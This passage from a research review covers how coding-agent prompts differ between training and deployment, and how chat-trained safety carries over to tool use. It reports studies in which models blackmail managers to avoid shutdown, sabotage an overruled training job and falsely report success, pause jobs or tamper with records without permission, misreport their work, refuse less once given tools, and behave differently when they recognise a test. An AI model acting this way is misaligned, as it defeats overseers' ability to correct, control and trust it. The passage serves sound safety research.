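The team's remedy chooses training examples based on changes inside the model. In settings where every performance measure fell, the model's internal representations of ordinary and shifted code had an average similarity of 0.940, compared with 0.982 elsewhere. The method combines this similarity with three other internal measures to rank groups of shifted examples by difficulty. It puts relatively more of the hard groups into training and more of the easy groups into the test set, then searches for the settings that score best.

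On Python search, the method raised RoBERTa's mean reciprocal rank from 57.4% with standard replay to 66.2%, and the other four models also improved. In program repair, however, PLBART's exact-match rate fell from 18.5% to 17.3%. Moving hard examples from the test set into training can raise the score without improving the model, and the method also used the test results repeatedly to choose its settings. Shi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be overstated. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same held-out examples.

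### From small models to current assistants

In LENS, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 89% of the time across user groups, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 88% of the time. Each model competed with an oracle of its own size, so the larger model could have given much better answers than the smaller one and still lost just as often. The similar loss rates therefore do not rule out that scale helps with unfamiliar prompts.

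Current assistants also have much broader training data than the models in these experiments. Each LENS model was trained on 5,000 or 10,000 conversations from a single population, whereas Seed-Coder's SFT data were hundreds of times larger and deliberately varied in style. The gains from mixed SFT in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments suggest that such breadth should reduce how much performance drops under prompt shift. It may not help with requests that remain rare in the mix, and later preference training on a narrower set of prompts could undo some of the benefit.

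Failures in the older code models show that a model can depend on names when a task should depend on what the code does, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. A current assistant has been trained on many more naming styles and can often read the surrounding files or run the program, so a 30-point loss from renaming may not carry over. It would still be useful to test an assistant by renaming the identifiers throughout a project, leaving its behaviour and the developer's request unchanged, and counting how many of the assistant's patches still pass the project's tests.

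## What developers ask for, and how wording changes results

Comparing training prompts with deployment prompts requires knowing what developers type. Little public evidence of this existed for coding agents before 2026. Several teams have since published or analysed records of real sessions, which show deployment prompts directly. Others have rewritten benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. These experiments measure the gap between benchmark prompts and real ones, which may differ from the gap between training and deployment prompts.

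### Sessions with coding agents

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool from Entire.io and agreed to publish the logs. The tool links each session to the code the developer committed and records whether a person or an agent wrote each line. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

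The most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code (18.2%), followed by operations in the version-control system Git (12.6%), writing new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). Only about a quarter of the prompts asked for new code or a bug fix, the work that benchmarks and test-based rewards mostly cover. Seed-Coder's preference pairs, for example, came from code generation and reasoning problems. A model trained on similar pairs would have little preference data for many of these prompts, though its SFT data might cover them.

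Another 31.5% of prompts fell into an "other" category. A language model categorized each prompt from its text alone, so some of these prompts probably made sense only with the earlier conversation. In a quarter of sessions, the agent assisted but wrote none of the committed code.

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, 69% used Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and none came from a company's private codebase. The log also omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, so it understates failure. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded and each of those scored zero.

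Between the dataset's April and September releases, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, while the number of repositories more than tripled. The agents may have improved, but the newly added developers may also have used them differently.

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. This figure includes reports of broken code and outright rejections, but also messages that add information missing from the original request, so it overestimates how often the agent made a mistake. Some developers describe a task over several messages and notice what they forgot to mention when they see the agent's first attempt.

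### Coding conversations in a chat window

*Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) studied an older way of working, in which developers chat with a chatbot. Its dataset, CodeChat, contains 587,568 conversations from WildChat, the collection used in LENS, and runs from April 2023 to July 2025. The researchers kept every conversation in which the chatbot produced a block of code labelled with a programming language. This filter misses coding questions answered in prose, and it probably includes some conversations in which people wanted structured data rather than a program. JSON, a data format, and Python each made up 20% of the code blocks.

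Among the English conversations sorted by topic, the most common topics were web design (9.6%), machine learning (8.7%) and low-level programming (8.3%), which includes modifying compiled programs. These requests have little in common with the contest problems in many training sets. About 81% of conversations had one request and one answer, and 3% had at least ten exchanges.

Conversations sometimes ran long for reasons other than errors. The researchers labelled the follow-up messages in 383 conversations about business tools and automation, the topic with the most exchanges on average. Among runs of three consecutive follow-ups, the most common was three changes of use case, at 16.0%, while three complaints about errors made up 1.9%. The history attached to a deployment prompt may therefore concern a different problem from the current request, and the model has to work out which parts still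 matter.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 cases in which an answer with a syntax error was followed by one without. In 23.0% of them, the user pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. Users asked a guiding question in 17.0% and added specific instructions in 16.4%. These figures do not show which wording works best, because the sample contains only successes. If users also pointed out the mistake in 23% of the failed attempts, doing so would have made no difference.

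CodeChat is better evidence about requests to chatbots than about requests to agents. The models in it ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1 and could not inspect the user's project, so users had to paste in any code they wanted to show the model. An agent can open the files itself, so its user can write less.

### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 agent sessions from 1,639 repositories. They took 14,789 from public chat histories saved with the tool SpecStory and 5,785 from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates because the log did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two reviewers judged 93% of a random sample of 200 to be genuine.

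The table gives the share of episodes with each kind of failure. One episode can have several labels.

| Failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint set by the developer | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreporting its own work, such as claiming that a broken feature works | 22.6% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosing the state of the project | 11.6% |
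| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Running a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% |

GPT-5.4 also attributed 36.5% of episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.4% to an underspecified one, and it could not determine the cause in 26.9%. These shares are approximate, because its cause labels matched the experts' in only 72% of a sample. Underspecified instructions mattered most when the agent misread the developer's intent, where they accounted for 44.1% of those episodes. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning links to separate pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled.

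Developers thus objected more often to agents ignoring what they had said than to agents guessing wrongly about what they had left out. When a training prompt describes a task and any solution that passes the tests is rewarded, the model gets little practice in obeying instructions such as "ask before you commit". Tang and colleagues suggest that such rewards may explain why broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes became rarer per user message. If so, training and deployment differ in what counts as a good answer as well as in their prompts.

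The balance also differed by setting. In code editors, 32.3% of episodes involved a broken constraint and 22.9% involved faulty code, compared with 49.5% and 8.5% for command-line agents. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause. Developers who fix a small bug in the editor without reporting it also leave no complaint in the log, so faulty code looks rarer than it is.

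### Short requests and long problem statements

Public benchmarks for coding agents mostly use a different kind of prompt. The SWE-bench family uses public GitHub issues, in which people report bugs or propose features. The agent receives the issue and the project as it was at the time, and hidden tests check its changes. People write issues for maintainers who may know nothing about their situation, whereas a developer working with an agent usually has the project open already.

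*Composer 2 Technical Report* compares several public benchmarks with CursorBench, Cursor's internal collection of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median prompt is 390 characters long in CursorBench and 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. CursorBench's reference solutions are also much larger, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. A lower score on CursorBench could therefore come from either the shorter prompts or the larger tasks. The tasks are private, and Cursor's engineers may prompt their own product differently from other developers.

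In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied what the short requests leave out. They took the first message from each of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then removed 871 of these, mostly because software had written the text. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of the remaining 718 messages into categories, and did the same for 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Professional developers had screened the SWE-bench Verified tasks for clarity.

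| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

Of the real requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem and, at most, some miscellaneous information such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Most real requests (87%) were written casually, while most benchmark problems (94%) were written formally.

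The 88% figure covers only what people type, and agents also receive other prompts. Of the 871 removed messages, 523 were plans that Claude Code had written and that were logged as user messages. These plans are also deployment prompts, and probably quite detailed. If none of the removed messages was sparse, the sparse share of all 1,589 messages would be about 40%.

"Sparse" refers to the kinds of information in a request, not its length. The real requests in SWE-chat averaged 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four public benchmarks. That difference is much smaller than the one between Cursor's medians, probably because a few developers paste in long logs or specifications, which raises the average but not the median.

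### The same tasks with less information

The sessions can't show how much a sparse request harms an agent's work, because developers may write more about harder tasks. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the request and kept the task fixed. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the text of each benchmark problem into the same categories, and kept the problems with content in every category. For 101 bug fixes that lacked only environment details, they added those details from the test environment. After quality checks, 381 tasks remained (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests).

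The model then rewrote the text in a casual, imperative style, leaving code, error messages and file paths alone. RealSWE tasks contain either the problem statement alone or the problem statement with miscellaneous information, in about the proportions found in SWE-chat. The project, the hidden tests and the reference solution stay the same. Seven models attempted each original and rewritten version three times, using a simple harness with only a command line.

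| Model | Original | RealSWE | Change, bug fixes | Change, feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

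The average loss was 6.4 percentage points, with 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. The agents took slightly more steps on average, possibly to search for information removed from the prompt, but this did not make up for the loss. None of the strongest models of 2026 were tested, and a better model might infer more from the code.

Kim and colleagues also stress that the ranking changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. This is weaker evidence than the general decline. MiMo's lead over Qwen3.7 Plus on RealSWE is half a point, less than either model's variation between runs. The team found a statistically significant change in the gap between these two models, but appears to have chosen the pair because its order had changed.

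### Content and style

The rewritten tasks differ from the originals in content and style. To separate the two, the team gave four of the models casual versions with all the original information, then removed one category of information at a time. The next table shows the four models' average scores.

| Request | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 56.2% | 44.2% |
| All information, casual wording | 56.2% | 42.4% |
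| Problem with desired behaviour (bugs) or motivation (features) | 54.4% | 43.0% |
| Problem alone | 46.4% | 39.6% |

Casual wording made no difference on average for bug fixes and lowered the score by 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons for individual models was statistically significant, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out an effect of several points. The test also covers only casual wording in which GPT-5.4 preserved every function name and path. A developer in a hurry may misspell a name or point to the wrong file.

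Removing miscellaneous information, environment details and reproduction steps from the bug reports lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and the loss was significant for each of the four models. In repeat comparisons on the two DeepSeek models, using other combinations of information, including the desired behaviour raised scores by between 6.4 and 10.4 points every time. Including the motivation in feature requests raised scores by 3.4 points, but most of this gain came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points without it.

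Results probably worsen more for bug fixes because a feature request already describes the desired behaviour. "Add a button that exports the table" describes the intended result, but "the export crashes on empty tables" doesn't specify whether the program should write an empty file or show a message.

The small effect of style in RealSWE need not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiment on contest problems rewritten as stories. Their experiment reworded training prompts, while RealSWE rewords the prompts given to models after training. A model can learn different habits from two differently worded sets of training prompts and still understand both styles.

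### A missing answer or a misunderstood request

The hidden tests check one particular behaviour, which the short prompt may no longer specify, so the loss of 8 points does not show that the models handle short requests badly. In one RealSWE prompt, the task is to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms that differ only in capitalisation. An agent could treat the two spellings as separate terms or merge them without an error. If the tests accept only one of these solutions, an agent that chooses the other fails even though it followed the prompt.

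Such cases could account for the whole loss without being very common. The four models fixed 54.4% of the bugs when the prompt included the desired behaviour. That rate would drop to 46.4% if, on 15% of the bugs they could otherwise fix, they chose a reasonable behaviour that the tests reject. If each unclear prompt left two equally plausible options and the models guessed, 29% of those bugs would need to have unclear prompts to produce the same drop.

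The way the team prepared the SWE-bench Pro tasks makes this explanation more plausible. These tasks come with a list of requirements describing the behaviour the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem statement before sorting the text into categories. For a bug, many of the requirements would naturally count as desired behaviour, so removing that category also removed much of the specification for the tests. At least 171 of the 381 tasks must come from SWE-bench Pro, because they use languages that SWE-bench Verified doesn't cover. The agents still had a separate description of function names and signatures where the benchmark provided one, which should have prevented some arbitrary failures.

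Even with full problem statements, the tests seem to reject many good solutions. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge 150 attempts at 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The official tests rejected 26 of the 80 attempts the model judged correct and accepted 28 of the 70 it judged wrong. The model will have made mistakes too, but a few points' difference in test scores still seems an imprecise measure of how well an agent understood a request.

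Another possibility is that the models memorized the original issues. *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. If recall depended on an issue's exact wording, rewriting the issue would lower the score. The casual versions with full information did not lower it on bug fixes, so memorization probably explains little of the loss there, although the file names and error messages kept in the rewritten issues could still trigger recall.

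Some of the loss may well reflect a real weakness in the model. The project's documentation, its existing tests or the behaviour of similar functions often make the intended fix clear, and a good developer would look there. To measure this weakness, researchers could show several experienced developers the short prompt and the project, ask them what the fix should do, and keep the tasks on which their answers agree with the hidden tests, since failures on those tasks would be due to the model.

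How much the results show about prompt shift also depends on how closely the benchmark statements resemble the models' training prompts. The resemblance may be fairly close for models trained like Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose developers turned issues and pull requests into training tasks, but poor for models trained on tidy synthetic instructions or on terse requests like those RealSWE imitates. All seven models, which came from five companies, lost between 10% and 16% of their original score. Such similar losses would be expected if the prompts contained too little information, but they could also arise if all five companies trained on similar data. Training one version of a model on full requests and another on sparse ones, then testing both on the RealSWE tasks, would distinguish these explanations.

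### Short instructions with enough context

In *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) took more care to exclude tasks without a clear answer. They built an extension for a popular code editor that lets developers highlight code, type an instruction and choose between two models' edits. They collected 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. Many instructions mean little on their own, such as "do not use R style, use python style". Others are just a pasted error message.

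The team kept requests about Python and JavaScript, removed trivial and near-identical ones, and managed to write tests for 109. The test writers saw the file, the highlighted code and the cursor position, and discarded a problem if its meaning was still unclear. Translating the problems into other languages expanded the set to 540. Of the 40 models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 solved more than 60%, scoring 64.8%.

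Instructions in the harder half of the problems were, on average, just over a fifth as long as in the full set, and slightly more code was highlighted. Since the test writers believed the context made each request clear, this suggests that models sometimes fail to use available information. But this is only a correlation. People may write less about edits that are hard to describe, and instruction lengths varied so widely that a few long error messages could greatly raise an average.

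When the team added the highlighted code to the prompt, the scores of five of the seven models compared rose by up to 3.5 points, and the other two fell by up to 3.7. The 540 problems are versions of only 109 original requests, so a change of 3.5 points corresponds to about four requests. Also adding the cursor position raised some scores and lowered others, and GLM-4.6 fell much further, from 56.5% to 44.8%. That fall suggests that information a developer would find helpful can lower a model's score if its training data rarely included it in that form. Chi and colleagues did not compare their prompts with any model's training data, so this explanation remains untested.

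Scores on EDIT-Bench correlated only weakly with scores on the Aider Polyglot coding exercises (0.24), SWE-bench (0.32) and the coding part of Chatbot Arena (0.11). Each comparison covers 17 to 30 models, too few to establish that correlations this small are real, and two of the published significance values don't fit samples of that size. The results give some reason to doubt that a high score on one kind of request guarantees a high score on another, but they don't support a much stronger conclusion.

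### Asking and waiting for the rest

When a request is unclear, an agent can guess, search the project or ask. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Kim and colleagues recommend that agents ask targeted questions before starting work, although the agents in their study had nobody to ask. They list *Ambig-SWE* among the benchmarks built to study such questions.

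RealSWE gives a rough upper limit on what one question could achieve. If an agent always asked what the correct behaviour should be, and the developer's answer contained all the detail in the original bug report's description, the share of bugs fixed would rise by about 8 percentage points. Asking about a random 3% of bugs would add only a quarter of a point. The agent would therefore gain most by recognising which requests are unclear, since asking about every request would annoy developers whose intentions were obvious. A fair test would give the same sparse requests to agents with and without the ability to ask, have developers answer the questions, and count the solved tasks and the interruptions.

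Developers can't answer questions at the start about requirements they haven't thought of yet. Lu and colleagues reconstructed tasks from SWE-chat and from one company's private sessions, using the whole conversation to work out what the developer eventually wanted. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement depended on a message after the first. They had a model write task descriptions from different parts of the record and checked how many of the final requirements each description fully covered.

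| Source of the description | 34 tasks spread over several sessions | 20 tasks within one session |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 26% | 49% |
| First session | 54% | 78% |
| All sessions | 75% | 78% |

The reconstructed tasks each involved at least 100 changed lines, so late requirements may be less common in small bug fixes. Still, a benchmark that gives an agent only the first message and then tests the finished feature would penalise it for missing requirements the developer had not yet stated. Some tasks spanned several sessions, and 33 of their 40 later sessions added or changed requirements. An agent working on such a task needs to keep its early work easy to revise and notice when a new message overrides an old one. Training on single, complete requests does not exercise these skills.

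## When chat-trained behaviour meets tool-using work

Besides writing correct code, a coding agent should stay within its permissions, report its failures and refuse harmful work. Developers have taught models much of this behaviour through chat, where a bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent that edits files and runs commands can cause harm directly. Most of the evidence on whether good behaviour carries over from chat training to tool-using work comes from invented dilemmas rather than programming.

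### Three explanations for blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model works as an agent in a fictional company, learns that its managers plan to shut it down, and comes across a way to stop them. In one scenario, it discovers that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from many other developers also misbehaved.

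*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, considers three possible causes. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have rewarded this behaviour by accident. Training for other skills might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

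They think the gap between chat training and tool-using work is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data on good conduct consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models that people used mainly in chat.

Several results fit this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the story was called Claude, but more often when it had another name. This suggests that the model's good conduct depended partly on recognising itself as the character Anthropic had trained. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, with no change to the later training. In a smaller model, misconduct fell during RL, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence against both accidental rewards and bad generalisation from other skills as causes.

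The RL result is good evidence against accidental rewards in the conduct training, but it hardly tests the effect of training for other skills, because the team ran RL only on tasks that target harmlessness. Misconduct also fell only slightly before levelling off in a scaled-down version of Anthropic's whole post-training process, but that version focused on alignment data too. The success of stories about well-behaved AIs as a remedy doesn't identify the cause either, because they might counteract a bad habit whether it came from pretraining or from later training on other skills.

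OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to its o4-mini on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. As RL went on, scores improved on chat tests of good conduct, except on a blackmail test. Training for other skills may therefore contribute to blackmail, even if it doesn't make conduct worse in general.

### The same request with tools attached

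If chat training doesn't fully carry over to tool use, giving a model tools should make it behave worse even when the request stays the same. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open models with harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. It kept the text of each request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. The averages below weight the models equally.

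| Setting | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 92% | 73–100% |
| System prompt encourages tool use, but there are no tools | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools available, with an instruction to answer in text | 77% | 55–89% |
| Same, but the system prompt also asks for tool calls | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools available, with an instruction to use them | 53% | 10–79% |

Making tools available lowered every model's refusal rate, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the instructions were to answer in text. Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect without the tools. The size of the drop with tools is less certain than its direction, because the scoring method also changed. A judging model identified refusals in the two settings without tools, while a program looked for relevant tool calls in the settings with tools, so a model that made one preparatory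 call before stopping might count as having complied.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect from the models' internal activations whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. The models apparently represented the harm but needed a stronger signal before they refused. This could happen if safety training had taught them to link recognised harm to refusal mainly in chat.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models tools and repeated requests that the models had refused in chat. Between 10% and 52% of these requests then led to an unsafe tool call. The team also reworded the requests to mention the tools, so the wording may account for some of the change. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model, but unevenly, cutting the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

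Stronger models show a related inconsistency. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in settings such as finance, law and software infrastructure. All six sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden tool call. With safety reminders in the system prompt, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs (roughly 5%). Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, after the tool calls had finished, so some of these models may have fetched restricted data and then declined to pass it on. That is less serious than sharing the data, but it's still a failure if the model wasn't authorised to open the file.

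None of these three studies compares models trained with and without tools. They show that models behave differently when given tools, but not that missing training data caused the difference.

### Adding unused tools to chat training

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by changing the training prompts. They started from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 and ran RL on conversations in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to talk the model out of its rules. The original conversations had short system prompts or none. For comparison, they added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some conversations and left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present.

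Scores on the agent scenarios improved faster when the training data included the modified conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misconduct substantial in its introduction, but its detailed section calls the improvement "small but significant" and plots it over training without stating its size. The more cautious description seems safer.

The result suggests that chat data can prepare a model for agent work a little better if the surrounding prompt looks more like an agent's. The system prompts changed at the same time as the tool definitions were added, so the result doesn't show that the tool definitions were responsible. Some of the new system prompts described situations where helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, which may have led the model to reason more about context. Separating the two effects would take one run with only the tools added and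 another with only the new system prompts.

### Training close to the test

Most of the other experiments used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4. The team measured the model's average misconduct across three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
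| Scenarios like the test, with responses that resisted the temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reasoned about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user about a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% result came from about 10,000 transcripts. The team sampled responses to test-like scenarios and kept those in which the assistant behaved well. If the problem was simply a lack of similar prompts, the small improvement is surprising. The model would probably have given many of these responses anyway, since it already resisted the temptation in 78% of test runs. Miao and colleagues similarly gained almost nothing from fine-tuning coding models on the models' own correct programs.

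The team also tried choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in training, and this worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good conduct in these scenarios. A reward learned from chat may thus have the same gap as the policy, and if so, more training against that reward would not close the gap.

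To get better responses, the team added instructions to the system prompt during generation and removed them before training. The most effective instructions asked the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed the ethical problem at length instead of simply not acting on the temptation, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

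The advice conversations look much less like the tests. In one of them, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains the risks on both sides and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. The user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and takes no action. Yet training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data.

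Again, improving the responses reduced misconduct more than improving the prompts did. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Leaving out this step raised misconduct to 19%, close to the 22% measured without any added training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the prompts raised it only to 2%.

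These results complicate the explanation that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety data had no tools. Training on advice conversations without tools almost eliminated the misconduct, whereas training on test-like scenarios with ordinary responses barely reduced it. The original chat data may also have lacked good reasoning about conflicts between a goal and a rule, which may have mattered as much as the missing tools. Matching the training prompts to the test prompts was neither sufficient nor necessary to improve the score substantially.

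### A better score without better conduct elsewhere

Training on test-like data lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best in that assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

One explanation is that several rules fit the test-like data equally well. Each scenario contains a strong goal and an obvious unethical way to reach it. A model could learn to respect human oversight in general, or it could learn to recognise this kind of story and refuse the unethical option. Both rules produce a low honeypot score, but only the general one helps when the situation looks different. The advice data vary more in detail and explain the reasons, so the narrow rule fits them less well. Kutasov and colleagues did not test which rule their models had learned.

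The released models fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate may also have depended on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation.

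Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, so its score is poorer evidence of good conduct in general than the scores of later models.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than skill, whatever the training data. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that how to do a task safely depends on its details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. For example, the command to delete old log files may be the same in two projects, but in one the logs could be the only record of customers' payments. They prove, for a simple class of control problems, that a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best action when the controller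 must also withstand disturbances.

They then trained a Llama 3.2 agent on customer-management tasks to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agent copied both about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it copied the safe teacher much less accurately. If this holds for coding agents, adding safe demonstrations for a few kinds of task may not be enough. Explaining the reasons for safe conduct might help it carry over to new tasks, as the advice data seem to have done, though Slutzky and colleagues did not try this.

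### Reasons, documents and outside checks

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this idea in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asking it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer.

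However, a neutral sentence about the question being part of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit of stated reasons may therefore come from something other than their content. The Anthropic experiments did not include a comparable control.

Anthropic also tried teaching principles without any conversations, by training models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents was about the test. In a smaller Claude model, the advantage lasted through further RL.

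That RL training again targeted harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive months of training on code. De la Fuente and Conmy give a reason to doubt that it would. They worked with a method from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on documents about its intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples. That paper reports that the method greatly reduced misconduct. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later SFT on harmless data could erase the good behaviour while leaving the model's other abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better when training had included the documents or some of the model's own ordinary responses.

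OpenAI's experiment with the o4-mini-like model gave weaker evidence that training on documents helps. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. After RL, the three versions had about the same average score on agent tests, which included programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. But both sets of documents improved the model's behaviour on the blackmail test.

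The two companies' results can both be right because their training differed. OpenAI trained on invented stories about other AIs and did no safety training afterwards, while Anthropic's documents described the model's own intended character and came before training on chats. But OpenAI's results show that a model can do better on blackmail tests without becoming more honest about failing code, which is a strong reason not to rely on blackmail scores for coding agents.

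Training on conversations had broader effects in other work at OpenAI. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of RL on realistic conversations into ordinary training, rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model given the same amount of RL without the conversations. The tests included harmful behaviour by agents and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended work). The count includes gains of any size, and similar tests tend to improve together, but the result supports Anthropic's finding that conduct learned in conversation can carry over to agents.

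### Newer models in simulated deployments

By summer 2026, blackmail was no longer the most informative test for the newer Claude models. Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures by placing models from six developers in simulated workplaces, where another model played the people and supplied tool results. They ran each scenario 20 times per model.

The scenario closest to coding is set in an AI laboratory. The agent has objected to a training experiment, its managers have overruled it, and the job is about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a file the experiment needed with zeros, then reported that the job had completed successfully. The other 11 models together made one hidden change in 220 runs. But many of them interfered openly, by pausing or altering the job without permission and telling the team.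 Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, Opus 4.8 in five and Opus 4.7 in two.

In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to help hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A model could do well in one scenario and badly in the other. Sonnet 4.6, for example, interfered with the laboratory's job in 11 runs.

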